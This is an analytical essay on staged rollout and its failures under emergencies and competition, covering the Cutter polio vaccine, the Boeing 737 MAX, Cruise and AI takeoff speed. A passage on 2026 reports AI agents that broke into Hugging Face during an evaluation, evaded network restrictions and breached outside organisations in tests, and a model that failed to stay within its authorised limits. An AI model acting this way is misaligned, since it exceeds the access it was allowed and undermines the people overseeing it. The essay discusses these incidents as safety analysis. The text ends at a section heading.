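A promise to replace a fast path gives little protection while that path is still the easiest way to make a change. Cloudflare already knew that its configuration system was dangerous. On November 18, an automatic update for an AI model that detects bots had spread across the network and disrupted it for about two hours and ten minutes. Afterwards, the company told customers it would prevent single updates from causing such widespread failures, and it planned to give configuration changes the same health checks and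 quick rollback as software. Seventeen days later, the work was unfinished and engineers were still using the old system.

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) set a deadline of the end of March 2026 and conceded that near-instant deployment "is rarely necessary". In a later post, Cloudflare reported that the work was complete. Most internal configuration changes now go out in stages, with automatic rollback. A server that receives a file it can't read keeps using the last good one.

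Cloudflare also changed its emergency procedures. During both outages, its security systems blocked engineers from tools they needed for the repair, and only a handful of people had emergency access. The company has since built backup access to 18 key services, and more than 200 staff practised using it on April 7, 2026. These are the company's own claims, and its reference to "most" changes still allows for some instant ones.

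Staged releases can still be frequent. One system had more than 50 in a week, with new ones starting before earlier ones had finished. Its free customers receive each change first, which is reasonable for websites, but a hospital group could hardly justify trying new software first on patients who can't pay.

Both companies had released their software in stages, but not the data that controls it. Operators of AI in the physical world could make the same mistake by testing each new model carefully while sending new dose limits, maps or written instructions to every machine at once.

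### Polio vaccine in April 1955

Jonas Salk's polio vaccine contained virus that manufacturers had inactivated with formaldehyde. In 1954, about half a million children received it in a field trial. Three laboratories tested each batch for live virus, and the organisers postponed the trial by four weeks after four of the first six batches failed.

The Public Health Service's *Technical Report on Poliomyelitis Vaccine* (1955) describes how the government licensed six manufacturers on April 12, 1955, the same day the researchers announced that the trial had succeeded. The government had begun reviewing batches in January so that children could have the vaccine before summer. The first 13 batches, four of them from Cutter Laboratories in California, went out within a day.

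The trial had used vaccine from only two companies, and Cutter wasn't one of them. The checks had also become weaker. Government scientists approved most batches after reading the manufacturer's records, and completed their own cell-culture tests on only about half. The records covered only batches that the manufacturer wanted to sell, so reviewers couldn't see how many others had failed, although live virus fairly often survived the treatment. *The Cutter Incident* (Treanor, 2006), a book review, notes that manufacturers didn't fully understand the inactivation process. According to the American Association of Immunologists' *Polio Vaccine* (2026), cell debris had shielded some of Cutter's virus from inactivation.

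About 400,000 people received Cutter's vaccine within ten days. Paralysis typically began on the ninth day after the injection, so most of the doses had been used by the time the first signs appeared. The recall came too late for most recipients, even though the government asked for it on April 27, after learning of six cases on April 25 and 26, and Cutter alerted its distributors within an hour.

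By late May, the government had counted 59 paralytic cases among 409,000 Cutter recipients, and 19 among nearly 5 million people who had received other companies' vaccine. The virus also spread to recipients' families. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* gives final totals of about 120,000 contaminated doses, 164 people with severe paralysis and 10 deaths. *The Cutter Incident* (Fitzpatrick, 2006), another review of the same book, gives a figure of 200 paralysed children, probably because it includes milder cases.

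A first stage could have caught the fault. The early count is about one paralytic case per 6,900 recipients, so by the rule of three, vaccinating 21,000 people and waiting three weeks would have had a 95% chance of revealing at least one case. The expected number of cases would have been three, instead of 59. However, the doses would have had to come from all of Cutter's batches. Testing each batch in three laboratories, as in 1954, would have been better because it puts no child at risk.

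### Covid-19 vaccines and the large trials

Vaccines have traditionally taken more than ten years to develop. The first Covid-19 vaccines took less than one, but they went through the same steps, as *SARS-CoV-2 vaccines* explains. Moderna's vaccine reached its first human volunteer 63 days after scientists settled its genetic sequence, according to *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines*. Companies then overlapped the phases, starting each one when the previous one had produced enough data, a method that *The early landscape of coronavirus disease 2019 vaccine development in the UK* describes.

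Vaccine makers also built factories and made doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked. The US government took on much of the financial risk by ordering doses in advance. *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation* puts these orders at $29.2 billion. If a vaccine had failed, the government would have lost money, but no member of the public would have received a dose of it.

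The trials stayed large. *The quest for more effective vaccine markets* reports that regulators received more data on effectiveness than is usual for a vaccine. Pfizer's trial included about 43,000 people, of whom almost 22,000 received the vaccine. Eight of them developed Covid-19, compared with 162 of those on the placebo. Regulators also asked for about two months of safety data after the final dose. The trial had enough vaccinated people to reveal a harm as common as paralysis was among recipients of Cutter's polio vaccine.

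It was still too small to find much rarer harms, so monitoring had to continue. In April 2021, US regulators paused use of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine after six people out of about 6.8 million developed a rare and dangerous clotting disorder. They lifted the pause ten days later and added a warning.

### Compressing a stage and skipping it

A stage must last long enough to expose enough people to the system, let any harm appear and decide whether to continue. An organisation can compress a stage by exposing people faster, deciding faster or doing other work while it waits. If it moves on before the necessary time has passed, it skips some or all of the stage.

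| Way to save time | Main cost | Effect on the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare the next stage during the current one | Wasted money if the release fails | None |
| Recruit people faster, at more sites | More people exposed before the first sign of harm | None, if they still resemble later users |
| Review results as they arrive | More staff on call | Little |
| End the stage before the harm could appear | Delayed harm reaches the next group | No evidence about delayed harm |
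| Release to everyone at once | One fault reaches everyone | None until it is too late to limit exposure |

Money cannot shorten the time a harm takes to appear. CrowdStrike's fault took a few minutes to appear, so a compressed stage would barely have delayed the file. The harm from Cutter's vaccine took one to three weeks.

How much an organisation may reasonably skip also depends on whether it can correct a mistake. *Invited commentary* contrasts the strict criteria for Covid-19 vaccine trials in the US with the free rein the FDA gave companies making early tests for the virus. That difference makes some sense, because a second test can correct a wrong result, whereas nobody can remove a vaccine after injecting it. But a false negative can send an infected person back to work.

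### What an emergency channel needs

An organisation should design its emergency channel before it needs one. *Fast Tracking*, a review of accelerated vaccines, passes on a similar proposal for a standing framework for fast trials. The same proposal would allow some paperwork to follow approval. That is sensible for routine forms, but the records missing in 1955 would have shown how often inactivation failed. The outages and the Cutter incident suggest several requirements:

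- The channel keeps a short first stage that nobody can turn off, long enough for the fastest serious failures to appear.
- A named person approves each use under written conditions, and someone counts the uses. If staff use the channel every day, most of those releases belong in the ordinary one.
- Each machine stores its last working version and can return to it without a connection. For a robot or an infusion pump, that return also has to pass through a safe state.
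- Engineers have a way in that doesn't depend on the failed system, and they practise using it.
- Monitoring continues after the release for as long as the ordinary stages would have lasted, and someone has the authority to withdraw it.

### When delay costs more than the fault

Sometimes the ordinary stages are too slow. In January 2021, Covid-19 was killing about 3,000 Americans a day. *Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies* describes a proposal from March 2020 to replace large vaccine trials with challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers. Its supporters hoped to get a vaccine months sooner and save thousands of lives. A challenge trial can show quickly whether a vaccine protects people, but with 100 vaccinated volunteers it could miss a side effect that harms 3% of recipients. A vaccine for hundreds of millions of healthy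 people would still have needed a large safety study, so the proposal might have saved less time than its supporters hoped.

The case for speed is stronger when a fault is already injuring people and a fix is ready. Suppose 100,000 insulin pumps have a software fault that injures ten users an hour. Engineers have a fix, but it has a 2% chance of containing a worse fault, which would injure 5,000 people if every pump received it. The table compares three ways to release the fix, including the four-day schedule that Google suggests for software.

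| Release | Injuries while pumps wait for the fix | Expected injuries from a bad fix | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at once | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.1%, 1% and 10% for a day each, then everyone | 693 | 0.1 | 693 |
| 1% for two hours, then everyone | 20 | 1 | 21 |

The ordinary schedule is by far the worst choice. The two-hour stage is the best if any problems with the fix would appear within two hours. If they would take more than about ten hours to appear, releasing the fix to everyone immediately is better than waiting. Users might be able to switch to injections during the wait, which would make a longer stage acceptable.

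The comparison depends heavily on the 2% chance of a bad fix, which people under pressure are likely to underestimate. CrowdStrike's engineers had a decade of successful releases. If the pump engineers had a similar record and put the chance of a bad fix at 1 in 10,000, they would expect only half an injury from releasing it to everyone. They would expect 20 injuries from the two-hour stage, so skipping it would look like the responsible decision.

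## Does staged deployment hold when developers compete?

Competition gives a company a reason to hurry a rollout, because a competitor can win customers during each week the company spends watching a small first group. This pressure lasts as long as both companies exist, whereas an emergency is a reason to use the fast path for a few days.

### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

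A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The "enmity" *e* is 0 if the team doesn't mind who wins, and 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, nobody knows how able any team is, including their own. Suppose all teams choose the same *s*, and one of them then lowers its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win. But it also adds a risk ε of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which have probability 1/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, so that *se*/μ = 1/*n* and

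*s* = μ / (*en*)

or complete safety if μ is at least *en*. More rivals raise the risk because each team is then less likely to win with its precautions in place, so it has less to lose by cutting them.

The table uses Armstrong and colleagues' equations with μ = 2, so ability can raise a team's score by up to twice as much as dropping every precaution would.

| Teams | Enmity | Disaster if nobody knows any team's ability | If each team knows only its own | If everyone knows everyone's |
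|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, the race is more dangerous when all teams' abilities are public. The leading team wins, but its lead limits how careful it can be. Suppose it is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level *s*. The second team could draw level by lowering its own safety to *s* − Δ, but this stops being worthwhile once *s* is down to Δ/*e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. A leader that is 0.3 ahead of a bitter rival (*e* = 1) therefore chooses a safety level of 0.3, which gives a 70% chance of disaster. A leader that didn't know how close its rival was would have less reason to cut safety so far.

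More rivals can reduce the danger. If each team knows only its own ability, and ability matters a lot, only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. With μ = 4 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five.

These results depend on strong assumptions. The race model has one prize and one finish, so nobody can learn from a small accident halfway through. Precautions in the model only slow developers down, but a real canary release that catches a fault early can save a company months of repairs. The model also has no courts, regulators or customers to punish a careless winner. Companies that sell cars or aircraft compete for years, and their accidents usually begin before the competition is over, so caution should be more rewarding for them than it is in the model.

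The race model may be too optimistic in another respect. In the model, a team that causes a disaster suffers from it as much as anyone, but a company that tests machines in public puts much of the risk on other people. Axios' *Robotaxis hit the accelerator in growing list of cities nationwide* (2023) quotes Nidhi Kalra, co-author of the RAND report on driverless cars, on the cities' complaint that they face "a level of risk we don't control".

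### Boeing's answer to Airbus

In January 2011, the head of Boeing's airliner division told employees that he didn't expect the company to put new engines on its 737. Airbus had just announced the A320neo, with new engines that it said would cut fuel use by up to 15%. That spring, American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade, warned Boeing that it was about to order hundreds from Airbus. By August, Boeing had launched the 737 MAX, a version with new engines.

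*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, cites an estimate that developing the MAX would cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new aircraft. Another selling point was that pilots of the older 737 wouldn't need simulator training to fly it.

The MAX had new software, MCAS, that relied on a single sensor and could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to a false activation in a simulator and described the result as catastrophic. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), assumes in its guidance that pilots will respond in four seconds. The committee's staff found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA or the airlines about this test.

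A new airliner rolls out slowly because the factory can deliver only so many aircraft a month. The Boeing 737 MAX entered service in May 2017. On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air flight crashed in Indonesia after a faulty sensor reading repeatedly triggered MCAS, the aircraft's automated flight-control software, killing all 189 people on board. This terrible loss was a warning that came while the fleet was still small.

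In December, the FAA estimated that without a fix to MCAS, a fleet of 4,800 MAX aircraft could have more than 15 further fatal crashes, killing over 2,900 people, during its roughly 30-year life. The FAA accounted for new instructions to pilots and assumed that only one pilot in 100 would respond wrongly. It let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, expected by July 2019.

A rough calculation suggests why this could have seemed acceptable. Fifteen crashes among 4,800 aircraft over 30 years is one per 9,600 aircraft-years. Even 387 aircraft, the size of the fleet by March, would fly only about 226 aircraft-years between December and July, so the chance of another crash before the fix would be about 2%.

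However, if deliveries had been steady, the MAX had flown only about 170 aircraft-years before its first crash. At that rate, another crash by July was about 74% likely. One crash is weak evidence about a rate, and the new instructions may have helped, so the true figure was probably between the two estimates. But the low estimate depended heavily on an untested assumption about pilots, and Boeing had a test result suggesting otherwise.

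Boeing also delivered nearly 150 more aircraft between the two crashes, increasing the fleet by over 60%. Holding deliveries until the fix was ready would have been much milder than grounding the fleet, and any ordinary staged rollout rule would have required it.

MCAS activated again on an Ethiopian Airlines flight on March 10, 2019, and the crash killed 157 people. China, Britain and several other countries grounded the MAX within two days. On March 12, the FAA said its review "provides no basis to order grounding the aircraft". It grounded the MAX the next day, after Boeing showed it how similar the two flights were. The FAA had been waiting for evidence that the aircraft was unsafe, whereas a staged rollout continues only if there is evidence that the system is safe enough.

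There is strong evidence that competition shaped the MAX's design. The evidence that it shaped the decision to keep the plane flying is weaker, because the FAA made that decision and doesn't compete to sell aircraft. The FAA's head of safety told the committee's staff that the agency relied on pilots to handle such failures. Still, Boeing would have faced pressure to resist a grounding, since Airbus could have offered Boeing's customers an alternative.

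### Cruise's expansion in 2023

Axios' *Cruise, Waymo push robotaxis amid doubts about self-driving tech* (2022) describes pressure on both companies to prove they could make money, which meant scaling up quickly. Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, had a $5 billion line of credit for expansion. Transport Topics' *GM’s Cruise Expands Robotaxi Service Despite Federal Safety Probe* reports that Cruise aimed for $1 billion of revenue in 2025.

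San Francisco officials received reports of 92 incidents involving Cruise cars in the second half of 2022, according to Fortune (2023), and asked the state to slow the robotaxi expansion. In August 2023, California's utilities regulator nevertheless voted 3 to 1 to let Cruise and Waymo carry paying passengers at all hours, as Engadget's *In 2023, Cruise's robotaxi dreams took a necessary hiatus* reports. Cruise halved its fleet after a collision with a fire truck that month, but its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, later said it was operating in 15 cities.

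On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) records that the car braked, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph. Cruise explained that the software mistook the collision for a side impact. Pulling over is usually a sensible safe state after a minor bump, but it was dangerous here because the software had misread the situation.

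Cruise met state officials the next day. According to the DMV, the video they saw ended when the car first stopped, and nobody from Cruise mentioned that it had moved again. The DMV learned of the second movement from another agency and received the full video on October 13. The DMV suspended Cruise's permit on October 24 because it judged the cars unsafe and because Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

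Mission Local (2023) reported that Cruise denied withholding anything and claimed that DMV staff had seen the complete video several times. A law firm that Cruise hired found that employees had meant to play the whole video but sometimes had connection problems. The employees never pointed out the dragging and preferred to let the video "speak for itself", according to Fortune (2024). The firm found no proof of intent to mislead regulators.

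Cruise later admitted to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay $500,000 (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). This admission seems to be stronger evidence than the findings of a firm Cruise was paying.

The law firm blamed a preoccupation with showing that the human driver had caused the accident, so competition may not have been the direct motive. But a company that needs permits to grow has a reason to keep bad news from the officials who issue them. Without that news, they can't judge whether the next stage should go ahead.

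After the suspension, Cruise stopped operating nationwide and Vogt resigned. Understanding AI covered the resignation in *Kyle Vogt exits Cruise, leaving Waymo as the clear robotaxi leader*. In the race model, cutting safety always improves a team's chance of finishing first, but Cruise fell out of the lead because of a serious accident and its handling of it.

### AI developers in 2026

Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that promise in its revised Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This resembles the race with public information, in which the leader's caution depends on the size of its lead.

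The race model can also be used to defend the change, because a company that acts alone may lose most of its chance of winning while barely reducing the risk of disaster. In the table, five bitter rivals who know nothing about each other's ability each choose a safety level of 0.4, which makes a disaster 60% likely. If one of them switched to complete safety on its own, its chance of winning would fall from 20% to about 3%, and the overall chance of disaster would fall only to 58%. The argument is weaker if a pause might persuade others to follow, which the model doesn't allow for.

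Later in the year, developers did pause. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. OpenAI then stopped part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). After an agent evaded network restrictions on September 20, OpenAI announced a broader pause in training and testing its most capable models.

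Anthropic also halted its riskier training environments for several weeks (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026) after its models breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests.

These pauses show that companies can slow down while their rivals are close behind. But they followed incidents, so they resemble the grounding of the 737 MAX more than a planned stage. OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra, a planned new version of its flagship model, is better evidence of discipline because a gate before release worked as it should. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) describes how the company dropped a public release planned for October because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

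On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first proposal without waiting for others. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match that commitment, and that Elon Musk endorsed the essay. But Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry didn't need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns.

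Agreeing to admit evaluators doesn't by itself oblige a company to stop when they report a problem. Coordinating on pace would require much greater sacrifices from the companies, and Altman's specific pledge didn't cover it.

This evidence comes mainly from digital systems, whose customers can usually keep using the previous model during a pause. A robotaxi company that pauses has to pay for thousands of idle cars, and a plant may have no older controller that still works. Pauses of a few weeks are also short compared with the months or years that some physical harms take to appear. The evidence from 2026 is encouraging about companies' willingness to stop after a visible failure, but we can infer little from it about whether they would wait a year for a harm that might never appear.

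### Making it costly to skip a stage

Liability can change a company's calculation before an accident. Suppose the team that causes a disaster must pay a penalty *L*, measured as a multiple of the prize. The same reasoning as in the simplest race then gives

*s* = [*L* + μ(1 + *L*)/*n*] / (*e* + *L*)

For the five bitter rivals, a penalty equal to the prize lowers the chance of disaster from 60% to 10%, and a penalty of one and a half times the prize eliminates it. The penalty also has to be likely. If a court could prove responsibility only half the time, a penalty equal to the prize would leave the chance of disaster at about 27%.

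A company can't pay more than it owns, so liability is weakest for the largest accidents. Compulsory insurance would help, because an insurer that expects to pay has a reason to demand a small first stage. Fines can also be far too small. Cruise's $500,000 fine was 0.01% of its line of credit, and losing its permit evidently mattered much more.

Mandatory stages with outside audits remove the advantage of skipping stages. If every team in the race had to keep its safety at 0.9 or higher, the chance of disaster could not exceed 10%, and no team would fall behind by complying. But an audit depends on adequate rules and complete information. In February 2019, after the first MAX crash, a draft FAA review of MCAS found no breach of the regulations. Auditors of a robotaxi company should receive the cars' records directly, since Cruise's presentation left out the most important fact.

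A regulator that can stop operations can act much faster than a court. California suspended Cruise 22 days after the injury and 11 days after receiving the full video. The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, but 135 days after the first. A trigger written in advance would reduce this delay, for example by stopping new deliveries after any fatal crash to which the software may have contributed. It is also easier for a regulator to act early if it can restrict only part of a service, as California did with Waymo's freeway driving.

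Regulators can face competition too. Mission Local reports that Vogt praised Texas for having a simpler process than California's and told an interviewer that cities "that are ready and willing to have this technology will get it first". A national minimum would stop companies from avoiding a careful regulator by moving to another state, though it would have to allow for cities with unusual hazards.

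Rivals can also agree to slow down together. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects, which reduce either enmity or the number of teams. Halving the enmity among the five rivals lowers the chance of disaster from 60% to 20% when nobody knows how capable the teams are.

Their warning about information concerns knowledge of who is ahead, not shared accident reports. If one company's delivery robot injures someone because it misjudged a kerb, other companies can check their own robots without learning how close their rivals are to the next product. Competition law may treat an agreement to delay products as collusion, so companies would probably need a government to approve or supervise the agreement.

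An agreement can be useful even if not everyone joins. Suppose four of the five rivals agree to complete safety and keep to it. The fifth would do best by lowering its safety to 0.7, which raises its chance of winning from 20% to 35%. The chance of disaster would then be about 10%, far below the 60% of an open race. But the other four would see a less careful company gaining on them, and each would be tempted to leave the agreement. A regulator could prevent this by requiring the fifth company to complete the same stages.

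## How much time would a fast takeoff leave for each stage?

A regulator that makes every company complete the same stages still has to decide how long each stage lasts. The right length depends on how slowly harms appear and how quickly developers replace the AI. If a stage lasts longer than a version stays in use, the version being tested will have been replaced before the stage ends.

New versions could arrive much faster during a takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who co-wrote the race model, describes three speeds of takeoff in his book *Superintelligence*. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries, according to *Superintelligence 6*, a guide to the book. The table shows how many stages a team could complete in sequence during an example of each.

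| Harm to detect | Length of one stage | Fast (2 days) | Moderate (1 year) | Slow (20 years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashing computers, as in the CrowdStrike outage | 10 minutes | 288 | Over 50,000 | Over 1 million |
| Illness from badly disinfected water | 3 weeks | 0 | 17 | 347 |
| Lead in children's blood | 7 months | 0 | 1 | 34 |
| A cancer that takes ten years to appear | 10 years | 0 | 0 | 2 |

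In a fast takeoff, a team would have time to find software crashes and little else. But a takeoff doesn't by itself put a new AI in charge of anything. A hospital could keep its old dosing program even if a far more capable AI appeared in a data centre. The lack of time is dangerous only if someone deploys new versions as fast as they appear.

### A fatal mistake by a well-meaning AI

Suppose an AI has broadly human values and nobody misuses it. It is better than people at medicine and engineering, so hospitals, water companies and grid operators quickly come to rely on it. It still makes mistakes, and every copy makes the same ones. If one of those mistakes is fatal but takes a year to show, it could kill millions of people before anyone knows about it.

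This could happen even if the AI is safer than people on average. Suppose doctors' separate mistakes kill one patient in 1,000 each year. The AI's ordinary mistakes kill only one in 100,000, but each year it also has a 1% chance of making a shared mistake that kills one patient in 20. Among a billion patients, doctors would cause a million deaths a year, while the AI would cause 10,000 in most years and about 510,000 on average, counting the rare disaster. Over 20 years, the AI would also have an 18% chance of killing 50 million people at once.

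The online essay *superintelligent ai will make mistakes* argues that practical skill comes from trying things and failing, so even a very capable AI has no earlier failures to learn from when it attempts something radically new. One reader replied that existing data may contain enough unused knowledge to do many things nobody has done before. That seems plausible for designing a bridge, but less so for predicting how a new drug will affect a child over ten years.

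Systems that work well alone can also cause harm together. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes this point about autonomous weapons, and compares them to the trading programs in the 2010 stock market crash, when some shares fell to one cent and recovered within minutes. Patients harmed by this kind of interaction might not recover. For example, one AI could send kidney patients home with dialysis machines while another cuts power to homes for an hour at night to save electricity. Either decision might be sensible without the other, so testing each AI separately would miss the problem.

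*AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026), a proposed standard for licensing AI, claims that history's most catastrophic failures came from well-meaning actors in broken institutions. That is too broad because it ignores deliberate killing, but the Cutter vaccine failure fits the description.

Google DeepMind takes the opposite view in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), arguing that severe harm is less likely to come from mistakes than from misuse or misalignment because ordinary safety engineering already keeps severe human mistakes rare. An AI that jokes about death without knowing that the user is at a funeral has made a mistake, whereas a misaligned AI knowingly causes harm that its developers didn't intend.

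This is a strong reply as long as there is time for ordinary safety engineering, which includes staged rollout. DeepMind also assumes that AI won't make large, sudden jumps if computing power and research effort grow steadily. But it accepts that AI could automate research, which might fit several years of research into a few months. Progress could then be gradual relative to research effort and still be too fast for a one-year stage.

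### Twelve newer versions before the first result

Suppose a developer releases a new version of a treatment program every month, and one of its harms takes a year to show. Then

newer versions released before the evidence = latency of harm / time between releases = 12

If each version has a 5% chance of introducing a delayed fault, there is a 46% chance that at least one of twelve newer versions has a fault that has not had time to appear. With weekly releases, there would be 52 newer versions instead of twelve.

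The evidence may also be hard to use when it arrives. If the fault is still in the current version, everyone treated during the year has been exposed to it. With a million new patients a month and one in 1,000 harmed, 12,000 people would have been harmed. If a later version happened to remove the fault, the evidence is of little use for judging whether the current version has a different one.

The developer could keep releasing monthly by overlapping the stages, as Cloudflare does with its software. Each month, a new version would go to a separate group of 3,000 patients, who would stay on it for a year. Twelve groups would run at once, totaling 36,000 patients, and everyone else would use the newest version that had completed its year. A fault that harms one patient in 1,000 would harm about three people if it were in one version, or about 36 if it were in all twelve.

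The drawback is that most patients use a version that is at least a year old. If the AI's error rate halves every four months, that version makes eight times as many errors as the newest one. If faster progress cuts the halving time to one month, it makes about 4,000 times as many, and few doctors would accept the wait. But these error rates include only mistakes that show up quickly. A new version can be 4,000 times better on those and still have a delayed fault that the old version lacks.

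Keeping the same version doesn't guarantee the same behaviour either. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* points out that users may discover a technique that makes a deployed model much more capable before anyone has tested the new abilities for safety. If hospital staff found a way to get bolder treatment plans from the same model, much of the evidence from its year in the canary release would no longer apply.

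### What AI can speed up

The hospital stage in the earlier example lasted 13 weeks, of which only six were spent waiting for harm to show. An AI might find 3,000 suitable patients in a day and analyse the results in an hour, which would cut the stage to just over six weeks. If the harm took a year to show, the same improvements would shorten the stage by about 12%, from 59 weeks to just over 52.

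| What people are testing | What AI can speed up | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| A drug that may damage kidneys | Finding patients, reading test results, noticing patterns | Months of damage before symptoms appear |
| A new variety of wheat | Predicting the effects of genes, monitoring fields | A growing season for each harvest, and several to include a drought |
| A new alloy for bridges | Simulating cracks, planning and running tests | Years of traffic and rust acting together |

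Engineers can speed up some of these processes. A machine that loads a piece of metal 20 times a second applies 10 million loads in about six days, whereas a bridge crossed by 10,000 heavy lorries a day takes almost three years to receive that many. But loading the metal faster doesn't make it rust faster, so the test can miss cracks that start in rusty metal.

One reader of *superintelligent ai will make mistakes* expects an extremely capable AI to avoid almost all mistakes by using simulation. Identical atoms all follow the same rules, so the AI could learn to simulate a million of them from little data. It could then build up to simulating cells, people and the whole world.

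This is promising where the parts are identical, but patients differ, and small errors in simulating atoms could grow at each step towards a whole body. The AI would also have to check its simulation against real patients, which would take a year if the simulation predicts damage after a year.

One long study might serve many versions. If a year-long study confirmed that an early indicator predicts kidney damage, later versions could complete a stage in weeks, at least for that kind of damage. Researchers should run such studies before a takeoff, while there is still time to wait a year for results.

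### Decades of inventions and slow adoption

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably compress decades of scientific and technological development into years or months, and that solving alignment would not settle everything else. If 30 years of new drugs arrived in three, ten times as many would need testing each year. Suppose 50 drugs a year now go through a final trial with 3,000 people each. The trials would then need 1.5 million volunteers a year instead of 150,000, and each drug's harms would still take just as long to appear.

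In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect much slower change. They argue that adoption can lag invention by decades where mistakes are dangerous. Organisations have to change how they work, regulators and customers want evidence of safety, and a more capable model removes few of these delays.

Recent experience mostly supports them. ENEOS took over two and a half years to adopt AI on one distillation column, and Utah's prescription pilot has moved slowly too.

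But slow adoption mainly delays the first installation. CrowdStrike took years to build up its customers, but its faulty update crashed millions of their machines in little over an hour. A hospital group could likewise take ten years to introduce an AI and then update it overnight. Slow adoption therefore offers less protection as AI spreads, unless regulators treat a major update as a new system. Emergencies and competition can also speed up the first installation.

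### Evidence that AI research feeds on itself

How quickly new versions arrive depends partly on whether AI speeds up AI research. *Superintelligence 6* gives Bostrom's equation for the pace of improvement:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the AI, and recalcitrance is how hard the AI is to improve. A more capable AI can add to the effort, but the remaining problems may get harder.

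Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when progress would keep accelerating even if developers added no more researchers or computing power. Their condition is

return to research × research gained from more capable AI × capability gained from better algorithms > 1

They set the return to research at about 1, because research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have each roughly tripled every year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. When algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient, the index rises by about 6.5 points. The condition is therefore 1 × *x* × 6.5 > 1, so each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by about 15%.

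The recent figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and engineers at Anthropic estimated that using Claude made them four times as productive. That is a factor of 4^(1/16) per point, or a gain of about 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high, but they also think the gain per point is rising. If the entire fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, the gain would be 19% per point, which is above the threshold.

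Forecasts vary too. In August 2025, experts gave a 20% chance that growth in effective computing power, which includes better algorithms, would triple by 2029, while forecasters with strong track records gave 8%. In May 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI could build its own successor by the end of 2028. Such an AI wouldn't necessarily cause an acceleration, because computing power, data or money could run short. In the first three months of 2026, developers cancelled at least 20 American data centre projects because of local opposition.

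*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* calls a takeoff within hours or days absurd because scientific and engineering projects don't run that fast. This is a good reason to doubt the fast end of Bostrom's range, but a weaker objection to a year-long takeoff, since much AI research happens on computers and has few steps as slow as waiting for a human disease to run its course.

Developers might not notice an acceleration when it begins. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which AI research can start to amplify itself before progress visibly speeds up. In this model, sharing improvements can also make the whole industry self-amplifying even when no single company is. A regulator that waits for an obvious acceleration before setting the length of stages could therefore act too late.

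Staging could become difficult even without a takeoff. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that AI could shorten research cycles without an abrupt rise in general ability, and if evidence about a system takes a year to gather, monthly releases would put out twelve versions in that time. Cunningham and colleagues expect any acceleration to come first in tasks whose results are easy to check, such as software and mathematics, and later in messier fields. AI could then design new chemicals much faster than it learns to predict their effects on people.

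### Would a well-meaning AI insist on stages?

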